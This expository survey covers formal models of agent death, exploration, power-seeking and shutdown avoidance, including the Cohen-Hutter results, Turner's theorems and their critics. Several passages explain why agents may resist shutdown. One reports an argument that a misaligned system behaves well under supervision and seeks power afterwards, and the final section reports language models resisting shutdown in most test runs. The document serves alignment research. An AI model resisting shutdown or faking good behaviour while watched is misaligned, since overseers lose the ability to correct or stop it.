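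For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, no outcome is worse than death. A life that ends early counts as if it had continued in the worst possible way, as with the Choquet integral. Extra copies of the agent never make things worse, because in Kosoy's definition the best-off copy determines the value. No choice of rewards can make this agent prefer death to staying alive, whereas AIXI will seek death if all its rewards are negative. The selfish agent therefore has a reason to resist shutdown.

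An agent that cares about something else has a different worst outcome. If it wants the universe to contain diamonds, its value depends on computations that describe diamonds, and its worst outcome is the loss of every diamond. It could accept its own shutdown if it expected the diamonds to survive.

The main objection is that people can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing, which the monotonicity principle rules out. Kosoy suggests several possible answers. Human minds may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. The formalism may also be wrong. A simple repair is to assume that the universe runs as little as the evidence allows, but this makes the theory inconsistent when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the same world. One could also accept the principle and its odd consequences. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still knew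 of no solution without a strange philosophical implication, but had found no new problems and still considered the theory the best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

Kosoy also answers that an agent has never died before, so it can never be sure that death is final. If it gives some probability to an afterlife, it will rank death above the worst possible life. But this attributes a preference for death to doubt that death is final. An agent that became more certain of death's finality would move death back towards the bottom of its ranking, whereas a person who considers some lives worse than nothing may have no such doubt.

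## Exploration that ends in destruction or incapacitation

AIXI may never open a harmless door that it believes to be deadly, so it may never learn that it was wrong. To avoid this problem, theorists have looked for agents that explore enough to eventually act optimally in any environment. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that, under one assumption about the environment, an agent that explores this much is certain either to be destroyed or to lose even the ability to cause its own destruction.

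### Optimal in the long run

Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy could achieve in environment $\nu$ from the history $h_{<t}$ onwards. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this gap, averaged over all steps so far, goes to zero. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and action 0 gives the same reward with probability 1/3. An agent that always takes action 1, except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, meets the weak standard in this environment because the exceptions become rarer, but it fails the strong one because its value drops by the same amount at every exception.

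Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. A policy that uses chance can explore at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, so that the probability goes to zero but the agent still explores infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presented the first strongly asymptotically optimal agent, Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it considers "expeditions" of any length. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. The proof requires that the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted, which holds for geometric discounting.

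Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its present position. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. A stricter standard measures regret, the shortfall from what the best policy would have earned from the start. Theorists already knew that algorithms designed for low regret in environments without traps will fall into traps where they exist. Cohen and colleagues showed that even asymptotic optimality, a weaker standard, leads to the agent's destruction or incapacitation.

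### Trying everything

The theorem concerns events that the agent keeps having the chance to cause. An event is accessible infinitely often if all of these exist:

- a kind of situation that a computer program can recognise from the history and that recurs forever
- a computable policy for the agent to follow from that situation
- a fixed number of steps $k$
- a fixed probability $\varepsilon>0$, such that following the policy for $k$ steps causes the event with a probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

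Suppose a delivery robot passes a weak bridge every day, and crossing it would take one step and have a 2% chance of destroying the robot. The robot's destruction is then accessible infinitely often, for example with $\varepsilon$ equal to 1%, as long as the robot survives and the bridge stands. Cohen and colleagues say that an event "becomes inaccessible" if it is not accessible infinitely often.

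They also assume that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1, the highest possible. Maximal rewards can still be common. If the reward is 1 on nine steps out of ten and 0 on the tenth, the value at a discount factor of 0.9 never rises above about 0.94. But the assumption would fail for an agent that could use Ring and Orseau's delusion box forever, because it could receive the maximal reward at every step.

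Suppose the robot is strongly asymptotically optimal but crosses the bridge only three times. Suppose also that a second environment is identical to the real one until the fourth crossing, then gives a reward of 1 at every step. The robot never makes that crossing, so its history fits both environments and it behaves the same way in both. In the second environment, crossing is worth 1 whenever the robot reaches the bridge. The value of its actual behavior stays below 1, and the gap never closes, because the real environment has no heaven. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second environment. That environment is computable, so this contradicts the assumption that the robot is strongly asymptotically optimal.

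The same argument works for any number of crossings and for longer manoeuvres. If a manoeuvre takes two steps, the robot must take the first step infinitely often, and each time only the second step separates it from an imagined heaven. The general result is called the Try Everything lemma. For every computable policy, every recognisable situation that recurs forever and every number of steps $m$, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will follow that policy for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often, with probability 1.

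Theorem 1 follows quickly. If destruction stays accessible, the agent makes infinitely many separate attempts at the policy that might cause it. Each attempt has a chance of at least $\varepsilon$, so

$$\Pr(\text{no destruction after } N \text{ attempts})\le(1-\varepsilon)^N\to 0.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%. For any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent therefore either causes it or loses access to it, with probability 1. The proof applies equally to the agent's own destruction and to other events, such as the destruction of a town by a robot that makes deliveries there.

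Theorem 2 gives a similar result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, but it covers only opportunities that arise on a fixed share of steps in the long run. If the robot reaches the bridge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, such an agent could stay off it forever without contradicting the theorem. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents they know of try everything even if the true environment contains a heaven.

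The theorem doesn't say when the disaster happens, so it would still hold if an agent first crossed the bridge after a trillion steps. A machine with a ten-year service life might never reach that step. The proof also relies on the agent having to do well in every computable environment, including contrived ones such as a bridge that rewards only the fourth crossing. The theorem doesn't apply if a designer can rule out such environments in advance. Cohen and colleagues chose the general setting because they want to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a fully observable MDP with finitely many states.

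### What counts as destruction and incapacitation

Martin and colleagues had to define death exactly before they could prove anything about it. Theorem 1 holds for every event, so it needs no such definition and requires only that some set of histories corresponds to the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues give a formal example, though nobody could write it out in practice. A person at a keyboard is shown a history and asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, and has some probability of typing "y". The event consists of all histories for which that probability exceeds 0.9 at some point.

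They also suggest two simpler definitions. An agent might count as destroyed if all its future rewards are 0, or if its future percepts no longer depend on its actions. In both cases the history formally continues, as it does in a death state. Neither definition fits every case. For example, an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine and then stop receiving rewards on the first one. On some theories of personal identity, it would still exist.

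The simpler definitions also need care, because the formal definition of accessibility requires that a finite history be enough to establish that the event has happened. No finite history can establish that every later reward will be 0. A modeller could instead define the event as the moment when the true environment makes any later reward impossible.

In this theorem, "incapacitated" describes an agent whose own destruction has become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had any way to destroy itself. For a person or an autopilot, they argue, losing every means of self-destruction would also mean losing a huge range of other abilities. They point out that, as mental hospitals know, even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-destruction.

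But the formal condition also covers cases that look more like protection. If engineers permanently fence off everything that could harm a robot, it is incapacitated in this sense, even though it can still deliver parcels. So is a robot whose chance of destroying itself falls towards zero as engineers keep improving its safeguards, because the definition requires one fixed $\varepsilon$. The theorem therefore allows a third outcome for asymptotically optimal agents, in which other people make their world safe.

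### Empowerment

Another measure of lost agency looks at how much the agent can affect what it senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, a paper from 2005, proposed it as a general-purpose goal that could help animals and robots survive without a reward for each task. In their definition, the agent's sequence of actions is a message and its later sensor reading is what arrives at the other end. Empowerment over $n$ steps is the capacity of this channel:

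$$\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_{t+n}).$$

Here $A^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions and $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading afterwards. $I$ is the average number of bits the reading provides about which sequence the agent chose, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing sequences at random. In a world without randomness, the maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce. For a robot whose four moves lead to four different readings, it is 2 bits. If two of the moves run into walls and leave the robot in the same place, it is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

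| The robot's situation | Can it still destroy itself? | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor with a cliff edge one move away | Yes | 2 bits |
| Yard with every danger fenced off | No | 2 bits |
| Every control broken except a self-destruct switch | Yes | 1 bit |
| Pit where no move changes what it senses | No | 0 bits |

The robot in the fenced yard is incapacitated in the sense of Theorem 1 but has lost no empowerment. The robot with only a self-destruct switch has lost nearly all its abilities but is not incapacitated in that sense. Empowerment also doesn't reflect every ability. A robot whose sensors fail while its arms still work has zero empowerment, even though it can still knock things over.

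*Empowerment*, an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), treats zero empowerment as equivalent to death. They argue that an agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a natural drive to avoid dying. This drive doesn't require anyone to choose a reward for being dead. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* explains that an agent in a terminal state has no empowerment because all its actions lead to the same next state.

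The robot has a reason to step back from the cliff edge if it looks two moves ahead, but not if it looks only one move ahead. Over one move, falling counts as one of four outcomes, so the robot has 2 bits at the edge, the same as anywhere else on the floor. Over two moves, a robot well away from the edge can reach nine different cells, which gives it 3.17 bits. If the cliff runs along the whole east side of the floor, a robot at the edge can reach six cells or fall to the bottom, and these seven outcomes give it 2.81 bits.

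*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) tested this kind of agent in a small simulated world made of blocks. The agent received no penalty for dying. It computed its empowerment over sequences of 15 actions and moved to whichever neighbouring state scored highest. In one scenario, lava spread from the opposite corner, and in one run the agent stopped it with a dam and a trench. An agent's choices also have no effect while it is switched off, so this type of agent would have a reason to resist shutdown.

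A related type of agent seeks as much variety as possible in its future actions and states. Its designers expected it to stay alive because they modelled death as a single state that never changes. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) argues that physical death instead increases variety, because the boundary between the body and its surroundings breaks down and the scattered remains can be arranged in far more ways than a living body. An agent that valued variety for its own sake should therefore favour death, unless its designers built in a distinction between the agent and its environment. Empowerment includes such a distinction, because it counts only the variety that the agent can control and sense.

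### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues use a small example to show how an agent that maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, can stop exploring. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to action 1 always giving a reward of 0, and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to it starting to give a reward of 1 at step $i$. It therefore assigns a probability of 1/4 to action 1 giving a reward of 1 from the first step, step 0.

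With a discount factor of 0.9, never trying action 1 has a value of 0.5. Trying it once at the start, and keeping to it only if it pays, has a value of

$$0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5=0.5875,$$

so the agent should explore. Now suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that action 1 will never pay rises to 102/103, or about 99%. Another attempt is worth at most

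$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455,$$

which is less than 0.5, and waiting longer does not make it worthwhile. If action 1 in fact starts to pay at step 200, the agent will earn half of what it could from then on and never know. An asymptotically optimal agent would keep checking and find out, but in a dangerous environment the same habit would eventually kill it.

Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. But the Bayesian agent's caution depends on its initial beliefs. In the example, it takes an untested action early on because it believes it can lose at most one reward.

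### Leaving exploration to a mentor

The same paper describes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs or lets the mentor choose the action. The mentor could be a pilot, a surgeon or an existing program that people trust, and does not have to be an expert at earning reward.

Mentee starts with beliefs about which environment it is in and which policy the mentor follows. It defers more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. Its probability of deferring is

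$$\beta(h_{<t})=\sum_{m\ge1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min\{m-1,\,t\}}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}(h_{<t})\Big\}.$$

$V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the amount of information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps of mentoring, and the constant $\eta$ sets how inquisitive Mentee is. The fractions in front add up to at most 1, so $\beta$ is always a valid probability. The sum includes periods of mentoring that could have begun a few steps ago because some lessons take several consecutive steps, and Mentee must have some chance of completing them.

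Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for an agent with a bounded horizon. The probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero (Theorem 3), because Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite and Mentee cannot keep expecting to learn a substantial amount forever. Mentee's value in the long run is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position (Theorem 4), and it can be higher. Once Mentee accurately predicts the results of both its own policy and the mentor's, it would notice if the mentor's were better.

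Neither guarantee means that Mentee will survive. It explores only under supervision, but it can still make a fatal mistake while pursuing reward. If the hypotheses that best fit its experience wrongly imply that a cliff is a safe shortcut, it may take that route without asking. Theorem 4 also compares the two policies from Mentee's current position, so it still holds if Mentee falls into a trap where the mentor could do no better. The proofs assume that the mentor's true policy is one of Mentee's hypotheses.

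Cohen and colleagues say that a mentor who can recognise dangerous actions would do better to block them and otherwise leave the agent alone. They designed Mentee for mentors who avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of trying them, and who might therefore not recognise the danger.

The experiments tested an approximate version of Mentee in simulated 10-by-10 grids. Each grid had places that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, all at least five moves from the start. Each cell also had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

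Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The experiment shows that the design can work with a mentor who knows every trap but does not know how to earn reward. It did not include a mentor who sometimes makes fatal mistakes, and it used only one kind of grid.

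### Regret bounds with an advisor

Mentee's guarantees don't cover what the agent lost before reaching its current position. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved a bound on regret, which includes those losses. An agent that doesn't know which of two actions leads to a trap cannot guarantee low regret on its own.

Kosoy's agent can delegate any step to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability $\epsilon$ of choosing the best long-term action. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each an MDP with finitely many states paired with a policy for the advisor. It picks one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis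 it still considers possible. If so, it takes the action itself, which is safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, it delegates.

As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent's regret shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, with total value scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999, which looks about 10,000 steps ahead, has a regret of 0.1 and delegates 10 times. But the constants can be large, and the one in the regret bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses. An agent that always delegated would avoid every trap but could earn little reward, because the advisor may only rarely choose the best action.

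### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the physical world may never see exactly the same state twice, so it can't consult a mentor about each one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) examined what it needs instead in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, the payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that action $y_t$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x_t$. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. It never sees the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do.

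They assume "local generalization", which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps, its probability of catastrophe can approach 1 even when the mentor is perfectly safe.

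The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and nothing learned in one section helps in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has no information in at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses the wrong action about 450,000 times. The average risk of a wrong action is 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving all of them is about 1 in 77,000.

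Help is much more useful if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues combine a standard learning algorithm with a rule that the agent asks for help when the algorithm proposes an action the mentor has not taken in a similar enough situation. The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the rule limits how dangerous each one can be. As the number of steps grows, the agent's risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

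This agent avoids catastrophe but doesn't try to earn reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to reward in MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They show that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. The agent never observes the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on which outcomes count as catastrophes. The guarantee therefore holds for every suitable definition of catastrophe at once, which means that the agent must end up in much the same states as the mentor. If situations have $n$ dimensions, both the total regret and the number of requests for help over $T$ steps grow roughly as

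$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

| Agent | Environments covered | Requirements for the helper | Long-run result | Compared from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Any computable environment | Follows a policy that Mentee considers possible | At least the mentor's value | Mentee's current position |
| Kosoy's agent | Finitely many MDPs with finitely many states | Never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | Close to the best possible value | The start |
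| Plaut and colleagues' agent | MDPs with infinitely many states, where lessons carry over to similar states | Follows a policy from a known, learnable class | Close to the mentor's reward | The start |

The third agent may need a lot of help. Ignoring constants, it asks for help on about 3% of the first million steps with one dimension and about 53% with ten. With ten dimensions, the share would not fall to 1% until about $10^{44}$ steps. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector for unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent some data in advance could greatly reduce the number of requests.

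The agent learns nothing from its own near misses, whereas a person who survives serious food poisoning may become more careful about food. Cohen and colleagues give childhood as an example of how an agent could learn from such mistakes. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child might break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown dangers to avoid. Cohen and colleagues suggest that researchers may need a theory of how to "parent" artificial agents in the same way.

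## Whether optimal agents avoid a shutdown state

An agent that already knows its environment needs neither a mentor nor exploration, so whether it avoids shutdown depends on its goal. Most of the models so far use a goal chosen in advance. Researchers have also studied what the best policy would be for most goals, without choosing a particular one.

The question of whether optimal agents avoid shutdown grew out of the instrumental convergence argument, which Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. The argument is that some things help with almost any goal, so intelligent agents with very different goals will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes resources, better technology and the agent's own survival. In Stuart Russell's well-known example, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

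### Shutdown as a state that leads only to itself

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They start with an MDP without rewards, which has only a finite set of states and the moves between them, and include shutdown as an absorbing state. They then consider many reward functions, each assigning a number to every state, and ask for what share of them the best policy avoids shutdown. The reward for shutdown varies like any other state's, so some reward functions make shutdown the best outcome.

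They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average is over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer affect its reward for being in $s$. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

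Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward forever, so its power is 1/2. In a state where it can stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of the two states' rewards.

The best policy doesn't always lead to the state with the highest power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first move is best for only a third of these random reward functions, and for most of the others it is a longer route than necessary.

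### Swapping rewards

The paper's main result about shutdown does not depend on a particular distribution of rewards. It applies to agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. Such an agent cares only about where it ends up, because rewards earned on the way do not affect the average.

Suppose a warehouse robot can settle permanently in room A, room B or the shutdown state, and its reward function gives 8 for shutdown, 5 for room A and 1 for room B. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A makes room A the best place to end up. The same swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours room A. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, because swapping again restores the originals. At least as many reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown as favour entering it. Of the six ways to assign the three numbers in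 this example, two put the 8 on shutdown and four put it on a room.

Turner and colleagues apply "most" to the rearrangements of any given reward function, or of any distribution of reward functions. The rearrangements that favor ending in shutdown never outnumber those that favor ending elsewhere, provided the agent could settle in at least one other state. The result concerns only where the agent ends up, so a robot may still pass through a room without staying. But a robot can't leave a shutdown state, so avoiding it as a final state means never entering it.

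Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that discount future rewards, but under a stricter condition. The futures that follow one action must include a relabelled copy of all the futures that follow the other. They conjecture but do not prove that very patient agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### One chance in k + 1

A vote among rearrangements isn't a probability. To get one, suppose the robot can settle in shutdown or in any of $k$ rooms, and draw all the rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Ties have probability zero and each of the $k+1$ states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best with probability

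$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With nine rooms, the robot accepts shutdown 10% of the time. This holds whether the rewards are positive or negative, because shutdown's reward comes from the same distribution as the rooms' rewards.

Now fix shutdown's reward at 0, the usual convention for episodes that end, and continue to draw the rooms' rewards at random.

| Rewards for the rooms | Reward for shutdown | Chance that shutdown is best with one room | With nine rooms |
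|---|---|---|---|
| Any continuous distribution | Drawn from the same distribution | 50% | 10% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Uniform from −1 to 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.2% |

In the last row, shutdown is best only if every room has a negative reward, which has a probability of $1/2^k$.

Turner and colleagues' theorem still holds in the third row, where the robot always accepts shutdown. With nine rooms and a shutdown state, any of ten states can get the fixed reward of 0. The robot settles in a room if that room gets the 0 and accepts shutdown if shutdown gets it, so it avoids shutdown in nine of the ten arrangements. A designer who follows the zero-reward convention and makes every other reward negative chooses the one arrangement in which the robot accepts shutdown.

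The result also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions would favour a large enough Dreamland over the alternatives. With 90 Dreamland states and nine rooms, the agent would choose Dreamland with probability 90/99, or about 91%.

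If this result is right, designers could get agents to stop just by offering them Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, so together they would count as roughly one state. Thorstad finds this reply attractive but points out that it gives up the counting argument, since we could no longer infer what an agent is likely to prefer from the number of states. That depends on how many different outcomes the agent's goal distinguishes, which we can't learn from a list of states.

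### From optimal agents to trained ones

Training rarely produces an optimal policy, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. In its example from the video game Pac-Man, the player either dies at once or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. If some setting of a program makes it choose death, swapping death's utility with that of the cherry or the apple may make it choose that fruit instead. A program whose choices can be changed in this way is "retargetable". If $n$ different swaps each turn every setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

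The condition covers even a program that picks one of the three outcomes at random. This program survives two times in three without preferring survival, so the "power-seeking" in the paper's title doesn't require a motive. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that always makes the same choice, whatever its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too little to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it aim for another room. Algorithms that explore better can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that the tendency to avoid shutdown will grow as this happens. They add that their results don't apply to systems that aren't retargetable, and are no cause for concern if a system's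 goals match people's interests.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent that has learned a goal from its training. Usually, many goals fit the same training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved just like one whose goal was to reach the end. When testers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or go on to other states, none of which it saw in training.

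Training did not constrain the rewards of these states, so a goal still fits the training after two of those rewards are swapped. Let $n$ be the number of states that the agent can reach and revisit often enough for its discounted visits to each to add up to more than 1. If shutdown is better under a goal, swapping its reward with that of any of these $n$ states makes staying on better. Avoiding shutdown is therefore better under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that do not rank the two options equally.

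More states count towards $n$ if the agent is patient. If a robot takes 30 steps to reach a room and then stays there, its discounted visits to the room add up to 0.47 at a discount factor of 0.9, so the room doesn't count. At a discount factor of 0.99, they add up to 75, so the room counts.

In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, while a room gives its reward at every step, and no reward is negative. Whether shutdown is optimal depends heavily on these assumptions. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 must choose immediately between shutting down and staying forever in one of nine rooms. If all ten rewards are random numbers from 0 to 1, shutdown is best in about 1 in 10^19 cases. If they are random numbers from −1 to 0, shutdown is best in 96% of cases, because a single penalty is usually better than an endless series of them.

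### Whether learned goals are like random ones

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake for the first time could steal it, kill it, frighten children with it or walk away. The number of bad options hardly affects the chance that a decent person will walk away, because people apply what they have learned about theft and animals to new cases. Current AI systems also learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. It might honour shutdown requests in unfamiliar situations for the same reason.

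In the other paper, Thorstad makes a similar objection to swaps in general. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had these two values the other way round. The existence of a swapped goal doesn't show that training could easily have produced it.

The theorists acknowledge part of this. Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of goal among the assumptions they would like future work to relax. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) says that training systems not to seek power may not be very hard if developers actively try, but that the incentive is still likely to show up by default.

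*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, without relying on random goals, that a system with broad, misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The high rewards it earned would reinforce the goals behind that good behaviour. After training, it would seek power more openly. If this is right, training could favour dangerous goals over harmless ones, but the argument assumes that the system has already developed misaligned goals.

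The theorems above don't include a request to shut down, which could change the agent's beliefs. Thorstad argues that an urgent request is evidence that continuing could do serious harm, so an agent that cares about that harm may prefer to stop. Turner and colleagues' theorems also don't cover taking power over people, which goes much further than avoiding shutdown.

### Random desires about the whole world

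In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent might have random desires but still finds little support for Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. In Gallow's model, desires assign a number to every way the whole world could be. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act over the other. Gallow concludes that random desires give no better than even odds that the agent will make choices that promote its survival or gain it resources. When critics objected to this way of assigning probabilities, Gallow replied that he would like to hear what the right way is.

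He does find that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second tendency, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The even odds are compatible with the one-in-$(k+1)$ example. Shutdown is as likely to be better than any given room as it is to be worse, but the robot still ends up in some room with probability $k/(k+1)$, because staying on gives it $k$ rooms to choose from. This is an instance of Gallow's third tendency. But staying on may also leave more to chance, which works against it. When a commenter described a decision with both features, Gallow replied that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger.

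Gallow and Thorstad also distinguish what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values his time more than the money. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank to get it. An agent's other goals may outweigh its reasons to avoid shutdown. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the case for instrumental convergence also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

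Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the argument. The paper models agents whose utility functions over a decision's final outcomes are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. An agent's power is the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that it can bring about. If one option gives access to all the lotteries another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the smaller set also lies entirely in the interior of the larger one, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

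Survival usually fits this pattern. A dead agent can't affect what happens, so it faces a single lottery. A living agent can usually get the same lottery by doing nothing, and can get others by acting.

This is compatible with the example of the robot that always accepts shutdown because all its other rewards are negative, since the two agents have different preferences. The robot gets a negative reward for every step it spends in a room, so sitting idle is worse for it than being off. Tarsney's agent ranks outcomes only by how the world turns out, and if it does nothing, the world turns out as it would have without it. That may be false of a real machine. If engineers would replace a warehouse robot with a better one after shutting it down, the old robot can't produce the same result by standing still. Survival then makes some lotteries available to it and others unavailable.

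Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve such trade-offs, so a comparison that requires one set to contain the other will rarely apply exactly. A looser comparison allows the outcomes to be relabelled first, but under it, the option with more power is not always more likely to be chosen. Suppose one option gives outcome 1 with probability 1/2 and outcome 2 with probability 1/3. The second option lets the agent choose between two lotteries. One gives those outcomes probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, and the other gives them probabilities of 1/6 and 2/3. Outcome 3 always has probability 1/6. The second option offers more choice, but an agent prefers it only if it likes outcome 2 better than outcome 1, which is true of half of random agents.

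Tarsney proves that no measure of power that agents with random goals tend to pursue can rank every pair of options. The theory therefore often makes no prediction unless we know something about the agent's goal. Tarsney expects the theory to be more useful for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Thorstad describes one of several recent studies of how language models respond when someone tries to stop them. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which newer models have since overtaken, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

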